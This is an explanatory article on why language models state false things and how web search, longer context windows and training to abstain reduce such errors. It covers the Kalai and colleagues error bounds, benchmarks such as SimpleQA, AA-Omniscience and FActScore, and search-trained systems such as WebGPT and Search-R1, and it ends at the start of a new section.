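# How web search, longer context windows and training to admit uncertainty reduce factual errors in language models

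## Why language models state false things

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but they give some wrong answers just as fluently and confidently. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A true statement can still be unsupported, for example when it has no basis in the document the model cites for it.

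In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave the name of an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said that it did not know.

Developers can reduce such errors by letting the model search the web, letting it read more text at once, or training it to say "I don't know" and to qualify its answers. Each change addresses only some causes of error.

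### How a model learns, and what it can draw on

Training has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to give a higher probability to each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nobody marks the statements in this text as true or false. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, pretraining provides only examples of fluent language, from which the model has to approximate the overall distribution of language. The result is a very good autocomplete system, which post-training then turns into an assistant using examples of good answers or rewards for outputs that people or programs rate highly.

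A trained model can get a fact from its memory or from the text in its input. Its memory, which researchers call parametric knowledge, is whatever it can state from its weights without reading anything. This knowledge ends at a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text stops. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reports a cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5 and October 2023 for GPT-4o. The input can include the user's question, an attached contract or a web page. Retrieval means fetching text from the web or a document store and adding it to the input. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. A statement is grounded if the text that the model received or cites supports it, but a grounded statement can still be false if that text is wrong.

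A model can also decline to answer, which is called abstention. Abstention is needless when the model would have answered correctly, and most methods that teach a model to abstain cause some needless abstention. A model can instead hedge, which means giving an answer with a stated doubt or a probability. Hedges are useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 of every 100 answers given with 70% confidence should be correct.

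### Four sources of error

The most familiar cause of a false answer is that the training text rarely or never mentions the fact. But a model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction (where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club), and required a right answer to all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without a reasoning step. Models had stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled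 them far less often. Writing out intermediate reasoning let the models recover 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Wikipedia is a common training source, so models have probably stored a smaller share of the facts found in, for example, a local newspaper.

Web search directly addresses errors of recall because the model can read sources instead of relying on memory. A model that admits uncertainty avoids giving a false answer but doesn't supply a true one. A longer context window helps only if someone already has the right document to put in it.

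Facts also change after training ends, and abstention works much less well against the errors this causes. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, with the dates on which each answer changed. They tested whether the usual signs of doubt in a model, such as probability spread thinly over many possible next words, could identify facts that had changed since its training cutoff. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these signs scored between 0.49 and 0.56, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.93. The activations therefore contain some information about which facts are outdated, but checks based on confidence miss it. The six models were fairly small, with cutoffs no later than June 2024, and the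 largest current systems may behave differently. Search is the remedy for these errors, because abstention depends on doubt that the model doesn't show.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on current clinical guidelines was lower the newer the guideline was. The decline was roughly linear, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. One likely reason is that newer guidelines had had less time to be repeated in other texts, which would make them rarer in the training data.

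A model may also state something false because it faithfully repeats a false source. Training text contains mistakes and conspiracy theories, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting those too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), calls this "garbage in, garbage out" and notes that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. A false web page in the input can also lead the model to repeat an error. None of the three remedies directly addresses this problem. Search can correct a falsehood the model learned in training, but it can also introduce a new one. A longer context window lets the model compare several sources, and training to admit uncertainty can make it decline to answer when they conflict, but both depend on the model's ability to tell good sources from bad.

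Finally, a model can misread a correct source. The preprint's example is the question of how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots answered as high as 7. DeepSeek-V3 errs partly because it receives the word as tokens (D, EEP, SEE, K), not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and correctly answers 1. Search doesn't help with such errors because the input already contains the needed information. A longer window helps if the model erred because it read only part of a document, but a longer document also contains more that it could misread. Abstention helps if the model is less confident when it is more likely to have misread.

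### The is-it-valid problem

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala began a mathematical account of why language models make errors about facts that are rare in or absent from their training data. They extended it to cover prompts and abstention with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, first in the 2025 preprint and then in the 2026 *Nature* article. Vempala works at Georgia Tech, and the other three worked at OpenAI.

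They ask why a model would generate falsehoods even if its training text contained none. A model could avoid errors entirely by replying "I don't know" to everything or by reciting random passages from error-free training text. But either would be a very poor model of language, and the proof relies on this fact.

The idea is to compare writing a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. Training text follows a probability distribution *p* that gives errors zero probability. The pretrained model is a second distribution, *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is an error.

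Now set an exam. Half of the exam texts come from *p* and are valid, and the other half come from *E*, with every error equally likely. The model sits the exam indirectly: look up the probability that it gives to each text, mark the text "valid" if that probability is above 1/|*E*|, and mark it "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate, err(iiv), short for "is it valid", is the share of exam texts that this procedure marks wrongly. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues then reads:

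err ≥ 2 × err(iiv) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the 1/|*E*| threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives to those texts.

The factor of two comes from how the exam mixes its texts. Each error that the procedure wrongly passes makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the exam, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as high. The valid texts that the procedure wrongly fails, because the model gives them too little probability, have half the share of the exam that they have of the training text. The model generates texts at or below the threshold of 1/|*E*| about as often as they occur in the training distribution, to within δ. At most |*V*| of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together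 they contribute only a small probability, at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The other texts that the model generates at or below the threshold are errors.

If a model cannot distinguish valid texts from errors, it does no better than a coin flip on the exam, and err(iiv) is one half. When errors vastly outnumber valid texts and δ is small, the bound then puts the model's error rate close to 100%. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a good model learns, so err(iiv) is near zero and the theorem does not imply that the model will make spelling errors. OpenAI's explainer compares the two situations to labeling pet photographs. Software can learn to identify cats and dogs from the photographs, but not the pets' birthdays.

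The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gives too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying all those probabilities by one common factor and shrinking the rest to compensate would improve its predictions. Training is incomplete while such a simple improvement remains. Consistent with this, OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in the preprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

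### Facts that appear exactly once

For facts without any pattern, the bound takes a form that is easier to use. Each question now has a single correct answer, drawn at random from a list, so that one person's birthday says nothing about another's. Let *N* be the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training gives

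err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Facts that appear only once in the training text matter because they help estimate how much the model has not seen. The estimate comes from Alan Turing, who showed that the chance of the next draw from a source being new is roughly the share of draws so far that occurred only once. For a question the training text never answers, the proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues treats the answer as if it were drawn at random after training, which is valid because nothing in the training data depends on it. The exam procedure is therefore right half the time on average, whatever probabilities the model has learned.

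If the training text contains a billion birthday statements, and 20% of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in the text, then sr is 0.20. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term subtracts about 0.005, and the third subtracts another 0.005. With δ near zero, the pretrained model errs on at least 19% of birthdays. The *Nature* article's figure of "at least 20%" omits these small corrections. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. These percentages also weight people by how often the training text mentions them, so Einstein counts many times.

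The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks random dates for the rest. In this example, its error rate would be about 20%.

Country capitals are at the other extreme. Training text repeats them all many times, so sr is zero, the right-hand side drops below zero, and the theorem permits a model without errors. Models do in fact rarely get capitals wrong. However, they have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though authors, journals and libraries repeat titles in many places, which should keep the singleton rate low. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks being poorly suited to storing titles, which databases do more reliably. A model's error rate can therefore be well above the minimum that the theorem sets.

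Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled experiments on small models. They trained simple word-pair models on samples of 10,000 film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, false statements rose from almost none to about half of the models' output. They then deliberately made models less well calibrated. In T5-small, a small neural model that they trained on invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. The theory allows for this, since greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the minimum hallucination rate. The method was less reliable in two GPT-2 models, where late repetition increased hallucinations and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%.

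### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns pretrained models that imitate their training text, and it does not make hallucination inevitable in the assistant that people use. The preprint describes a trivial counterexample, a program with a fixed database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. The bound does not rule out this program because δ is large when outputs do not occur with the frequencies of ordinary text. Adding more "I don't know" replies to the pretraining text would not have this effect. To avoid inventing birthdays, a model has to abstain on the particular questions it cannot answer, not just as often as its training text does. Post-training could teach that, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it has only partly succeeded because tests give no credit for abstaining.

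"Calibration" has two meanings here. In the first, measured by δ, it means that a model generates certain texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. For a user, it means that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A model that abstains freely could have a large δ and still be well calibrated in the user's sense, which is the meaning used from here on.

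Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the 2023 framework to prove that a model which produces statements absent from its training text will, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated in the theorem's sense. More training text alone does not prevent this if the model still produces such statements. The proof assumes that the model has no information about which unseen statements are true, and it does not account for the prompt. Abstention avoids the problem because the model does not produce the statement. Search and a longer context window weaken the assumption, since a relevant page in the input is evidence about which statements are true.

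## How factual errors are counted

Researchers have to decide what counts as an error and what to divide the number of errors by before they can measure whether search, a longer context window or abstention lowers the error rate. Either choice can change which of two models has the lower rate.

Most tests are one of three kinds. Short-answer tests use questions with one correct answer and count false answers. Document tests give the model a text to summarise and count statements that the text doesn't support, even if they are true. Long-answer tests split each answer into separate claims and count those for which the checker finds no support in Wikipedia or search results.

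### Short questions with one answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions about facts that should not change over time. A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. All the usual measures come from the share of responses that receive each grade.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers wrongly. Accuracy on attempted questions leaves out abstentions, so it is the number of right answers divided by the number of right and wrong answers. The guess rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

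Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on this test. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 24% (24 of 99) | 46% (22 of 48) |
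| Guess rate | 99% (75 of 76) | 33% (26 of 78) |

o4-mini scores slightly better than GPT-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but far worse on every other measure. Per hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy, as most do, would place o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini.

A developer could also game any one of these measures if it were reported alone. Having the model guess whenever it is unsure maximises accuracy. Having it abstain on every question reduces the error rate and the guess rate to zero, and having it answer only the question it is surest of can bring accuracy on attempted questions to 100%. A useful report therefore gives accuracy together with at least one of the other measures. None of the four shows how many abstentions were needless. To find out, a researcher has to ask the model the same questions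 again and require an answer.

### Putting a price on a wrong answer

A single score can combine accuracy and errors if wrong answers cost something. Some school examinations have long done this to discourage blind guessing, and Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, it can expect this many points from answering:

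*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*. The confidence threshold is therefore

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and "I don't know" earns zero. With *L* = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with *L* = 3 and 90% with *L* = 9. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets *L* to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Under accuracy scoring, that guess can raise the score but not lower it. If a wrong answer loses more than 1/364 of a point, guessing lowers the expected score.

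With a penalty of *L* = 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51 points per hundred SimpleQA questions, and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4. At *L* = 3 the scores are −201 and −56. The two models tie at *L* = 2/49, or about 0.04, and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher at any larger penalty. Someone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini.

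Both models still score below zero at *L* = 1, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them. A model's total is positive only if its accuracy on attempted questions is above *t*, which is 50% at this penalty, and GPT-5-thinking-mini's is 46%. It abstained on more than half the questions but still answered too many for that penalty. These totals apply the penalty after the fact, so a model that knew it in advance might have abstained more often.

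### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, built a penalty of *L* = 1 into AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall launched in November 2025. A language-model agent wrote the first version's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. To make it, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and repaired others that were ambiguous or wrong. These changes alone lower most models' scores, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

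In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, models answer each question once, without tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and ranges from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct. This differs slightly from the guess rate because partial answers lower it, just as abstentions do.

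The guess rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly, but the name "hallucination rate" makes it easy to misread as a share of all questions. On the first version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a guess rate of 86%. It therefore answered 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%) and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 6%. This fits the net score of 20 that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026, since 57 − 37 = 20.

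The table below applies the same conversion to current scores. Each model has several effort settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives results for two Google models at high effort and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis has since added Claude Fable 5.2, also at maximum effort, to its page for the test. The net scores are the company's own. The error rates, the scores at higher penalties, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the guess rate of Fable 5.2 are calculated from its published figures, and rounding could shift some of them by several points.

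| Model and effort | Accuracy | Guess rate | Error rate | Net score (*L* = 1) | Score at *L* = 3 | Score at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

The ranking of the models depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Fable 5.2 leads clearly when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. At *L* = 3 it is level with the two Gemini models after rounding. At *L* = 9 Argon leads, although it answers the fewest questions correctly of the four. Fable 5.2 also has a higher guess rate than Opus 5.5 but a lower error rate, because it lacks the right answer to far fewer questions. The guess rate describes only what a model does when it lacks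 the right answer, so anyone who wants to know how often a model will give a false answer needs the error rate.

OpenAI's newest models guess more than any of these except perhaps Fable 5.2. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 17, 2026), Artificial Analysis reported guess rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Fable 5.2, so its accuracy was between about 65% and 79% and its error rate between roughly 12% and 21%.

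The guess rates of OpenAI's models fell this year and then rose part of the way back. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 50% and its successor 59%. That rise doesn't necessarily mean more false answers. If a new model learns the answers to questions on which the old one abstained, the same number of guesses makes up a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

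Chance can also move accuracy by almost two points in either direction when a model gets one attempt at each of 3,000 questions, and it can move a guess rate based on 1,000 missed questions by about three. The four-point gap between Astra and Sol is therefore weak evidence that they differ, but the gap between Carbon's 11% and Astra's 59% is far too large to be luck. Leaked questions don't seem to distort the scores much. When the company launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' results on published and unpublished questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points.

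Differences in effort setting matter more. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a rate far below the 11% in the table and doesn't name an effort setting. The company's own page lists Carbon at 4% at medium effort, so Voss most likely used that result. Voss also presents the 4.2% as a share of factual questions in general, but it is a share of the questions Carbon did not answer correctly. Since the report implies that Carbon answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, its error rate across all questions at that setting was at most 2.3%.

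A model that knows little can also have a very low guess rate. On version 1.1, the lowest rate after the two Gemini models is 8%, from a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B. In August, Artificial Analysis ranked another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, first on the earlier version, with a rate of 1%. Kalai and colleagues explain this with the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

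Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AA-Omniscience* that models with less knowledge but a low guess rate, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, may suit systems with external tools, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can pass the question to a search engine. They also found that models with equal accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their guess rates, the share of the remaining questions they answered wrongly, were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

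### Long answers, checked claim by claim

An explanation or biography may contain fifty claims, of which forty-five are true, so a single grade doesn't suit it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore splits each answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and measures the percentage that a trusted source supports. ChatGPT scored 58% on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, with Wikipedia as the source. The score leaves out prompts on which the model abstains, so it is the long-answer counterpart of accuracy on attempted questions.

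Wikipedia covers only some subjects. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, replaced it with web search. They wrote a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, called LongFact, with the help of GPT-4, and built an automatic checker called SAFE. SAFE uses a language model to carry out these steps:

1. Split the answer into individual facts.
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
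3. Discard facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining fact, write a Google query, read the results, and write further queries if needed.
5. Decide whether the results support the fact.

SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts they had already checked. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE to be right in 76. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. This is good evidence that it can replace hurried human checkers, but its verdicts can still be wrong. It can reject a true claim about an obscure subject because Google returns nothing useful, or accept a popular myth because many pages repeat it.

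A model can raise its percentage of supported claims by writing only one safe sentence. In a long answer, it can abstain without saying so, by leaving a claim out. Wei and colleagues therefore combine precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a form of recall, which measures how complete the answer is. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, the number a reader is assumed to want, and is capped at 1. Their score, F1@*K*, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

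With *K* = 64, one of the published settings for F1@*K*, an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.63, for a score of 0.70. An answer with only 4 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.06, so it scores 0.12. *K* plays the same role as *L* in short-answer tests, since it sets how much a missing claim matters compared with a false one. With a large *K*, a model scores higher by writing more, even if some of the additions are wrong. F1@*K* can therefore penalise a model that has learned to leave out claims it doubts, so a study of abstention in long answers should report precision and the number of claims separately.

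Later tests have built on this method. HalluHard, for example, applies claim checking to conversations of several turns.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

The third kind of test depends as little as possible on what a model remembers from training. Vectara, which sells software for searching and questioning documents, runs a leaderboard that asks each model to summarize the same set of unpublished articles. A detector called HHEM compares each summary with its article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as one hallucination, however many invented details it contains, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries below that threshold.

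Checking a summary against its source article shows whether the article supports each statement, not whether the statement is true. A summary can pass while repeating a wrong date from the article, and a correct date added from memory counts as unsupported even though a reader might welcome it. Human judges disagree about whether some additions are supported, such as those that follow from common sense.

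Automatic detectors have trouble with them too, which makes small differences on the leaderboard less reliable. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper with authors from Vectara, introduces an alternative called FaithJudge. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved text.) People first label the hallucinations in several models' summaries of an article. A language model then uses those labelled examples to judge a new summary of the same article. Its verdicts agreed with human judgments notably more often than those of existing automatic methods. However, people have to label examples for every article, which makes the test harder to extend to new texts.

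A model can do well on Vectara's leaderboard and badly on AA-Omniscience because the two tests call for different abilities. Vectara's leaderboard requires a model to read a text accurately and add nothing when summarising it, while AA-Omniscience requires it to have a fact in memory or detect that it doesn't. A small model with a poor memory may summarise an article faithfully, since everything it needs is on the page, yet invent an answer when asked about an obscure court case. A model with an excellent memory may fill out a summary with facts that the article doesn't mention.

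Once a web search has fetched the right page, a question that tested a model's memory tests its reading instead. How often the model guesses without tools is then a poor guide to how often it will be wrong with search.

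## How a model searches the web and answers from what it finds

A model with web search can read a source before it answers, but it can still give a false answer if it doesn't search, searches for the wrong thing or misreads the results.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user asks when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, shows, step by step, how the company's system handles this question.

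Claude first decides whether to search. According to the guide, it searches for information that is current, changeable or outside its training data, such as news and prices, and answers questions about mathematics, established facts and other stable knowledge from memory. By that standard, Claude hardly needs to search for a birth date, but it does so in the example. Developers can instruct Claude to search more or less readily. Some systems always search before answering, including the model in one of OpenAI's older interfaces for developers.

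Claude then writes a query, "claude shannon birth date", and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. Each result has an address, a title, the date of the last update and some text. Models usually see only the top of the list, so they can miss the right page if it is ranked too low. The research systems described below that were trained with rewards to search receive three to ten results per query.

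If those results don't answer the question, OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page, look for a phrase within it, and search again with a better query. Microsoft also offers a faster mode for quick lookups, in which the model sends the user's question to the search tool unchanged and answers from the top-ranked pages without planning further steps.

The system places the search results in the model's input, where they take up space in the context window like any other text. The Shannon question is only a few words long, but answering it used 6,039 input tokens.

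Finally, Claude answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The citation includes an extract of up to 150 characters from the source. Here it gives Shannon's dates and breaks off partway through a list of professions, so a reader who checks only the extract can confirm the date but not the town.

Google links each citation to a specific part of the answer. In its example, the sentence about Spain winning Euro 2024 cites Al Jazeera, and the next one, about Spain's record fourth title, cites UEFA. OpenAI's system can also list every page the model consulted, which is often more than it cites. Readers can use a citation to check a claim, but the model can cite a page that doesn't support it.

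### From a single retrieval to a browser

Earlier systems retrieved text once, automatically, before the model wrote anything. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this design its name. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a list of numbers, a second did the same for the question, and the system picked the passages whose numbers best matched the question's. A language model called BART then wrote the answer. If *x* is the question, *z* a passage and *y* an answer, the system gives that answer with probability

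p(*y*|*x*) ≈ Σ p(*z*|*x*) × p(*y*|*x*, *z*)

The sum includes only the top-ranked passages, so the two sides are approximately equal. The first factor, p(*z*|*x*), is the weight the system gives to a passage, and it grows exponentially with the quality of the match. The second factor is the probability that the model generates *y* when given that passage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system retrieves Shannon's biography with a weight of 0.6, a history of Bell Labs with 0.3 and a page about another Shannon with 0.1. The model would give the correct birth date with a probability of 0.95 after reading the first, 0.4 after the second and 0.1 after the third. Overall, the system gives the correct date with a probability of 0.57 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.70. It can fail because the right passage gets too little weight or because the model answers wrongly despite reading it.

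Lewis and colleagues trained the question network and BART together on pairs of questions and answers. They did not label which passage the system should retrieve, though the retriever had already learned from labelled passages in earlier work. Training raised the scores of passages that made the correct answer more likely. Developers could update the system's information by replacing the collection of passages. Later systems mostly put several passages in the input together, so the model has to weigh them against each other as it writes.

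One search is often not enough, because the first page may only show what to look for next. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) therefore gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far. It replied with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling or quoting a passage. After at most 100 actions, it wrote its answer using the question and the passages it had quoted.

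GPT-3 learned these commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that this second model scored highest. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They judged coherence and usefulness as well as accuracy, so the 56% doesn't measure accuracy alone. The judges could use the quoted passages to check claims without doing their own research.

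### Learning to search by reward

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model by trial and error instead of on demonstrations. The model writes out its reasoning and, when it lacks information, writes a query between two special markers. The program running the model detects the markers, sends the query to a search engine, inserts the top three passages into the text and lets the model continue. This repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

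During training, the model received a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. There was no separate reward for searching, but a model with 7 billion parameters learned to search more often as training went on. Training adjusted the model only on text it had written and skipped the passages it retrieved. When training included those passages, the model's average score on seven sets of questions fell from 43% to 34%.

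One-shot retrieval with the same base model scored 30%. Search-R1's advantage over it was larger on questions that require several facts in sequence. The average on the four sets of these questions rose from 20% with one-shot retrieval to 36% with Search-R1, while the average on the other three sets rose from 44% to 53%. Some of this gain probably comes from practice with the question format, which the one-shot system didn't get. Reward training without any search raised the model's average from 18% to about 27%.

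Like ordinary accuracy scoring, the reward gives the model no reason to abstain when its searches fail. It also depends only on the final answer, so it can't be used to tell which query went wrong.

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) addresses the second problem. In its example, a model is asked which actor, born on February 15, 1914, starred in the film *An Annapolis Story*. The model comes up with the correct candidate, Kevin McCarthy, and searches for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy". The search returns results about the American politician of that name, born in 1965, and the model gives up. When the query includes the word "actor", the model finds the right man.

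SmartSearch scores every query during training. A simple rule checks whether the query returns too many documents the model has already seen, and a second model judges whether the query was necessary and whether the results contain the information the model needed. Bad queries lower the reward for a correct answer, and good queries raise the reward for a wrong one. The second model also rewrites bad queries, and the search continues from the new version so that the two outcomes can be compared during training.

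With a 3-billion-parameter model, SmartSearch averaged 37.5% on four sets of multi-step questions, and Search-R1 averaged 24.5%. Only part of the difference comes from better queries. SmartSearch first trains the model to imitate successful searches, and that stage alone reached 28.7% even when Wen and colleagues did not select the examples for query quality. With ordinary reward training in the last stage, the score reached 34.8%, so scoring and rewriting queries at that stage added 2.7 points. These systems mostly used small models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to current products.

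### Where the wrong answers come from

A model with search can give a false answer in three ways. It can skip the search and recall a wrong answer, search without finding the correct answer and then guess, or find the correct answer and misread it. Finding the correct answer means that a passage containing it enters the model's input, so a search that returns only pages with wrong answers counts as not finding it.

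Let *s* be the share of questions on which the model searches and *f* the share of those searches that find the answer. The model is wrong with probability *w* when it doesn't search, *g* when it searches and finds nothing, and *m* when it has the answer in front of it. The error rate, as a share of all questions, is

(1 − *s*)*w* + *s*(1 − *f*)*g* + *sfm*

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not measured. They assume that the model searches on 90% of questions and that 85% of the searches find the answer.

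| How the error arises | Calculation | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search, and memory is wrong | 10% × 40% | 4.0% |
| Search finds nothing, and the model guesses wrongly | 90% × 15% × 60% | 8.1% |
| Search finds the answer, and the model misreads it | 90% × 85% × 5% | 3.8% |
| Total | | about 16% |

Failed searches cause half of the errors in this example, although they occur on fewer than one question in seven. If 95% of searches found the answer, the total error rate would fall to 11%. If the model abstained on half of the questions it now gets wrong by guessing after a failed search, the rate would fall to 12%. Halving the misreadings would lower it only to 14%.

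How often a model is wrong after a failed search depends on what it remembers and whether it will decline to answer. In one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, presumably from memory. It failed on the other 88%, well above the 60% assumed here.

Searching on every question would lower the total from 16% to 13%, if the extra searches went as well as the others. But a model that skipped the search only when its memory was right would lower it to 12%, with fewer searches.

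### Do models search when they need to?

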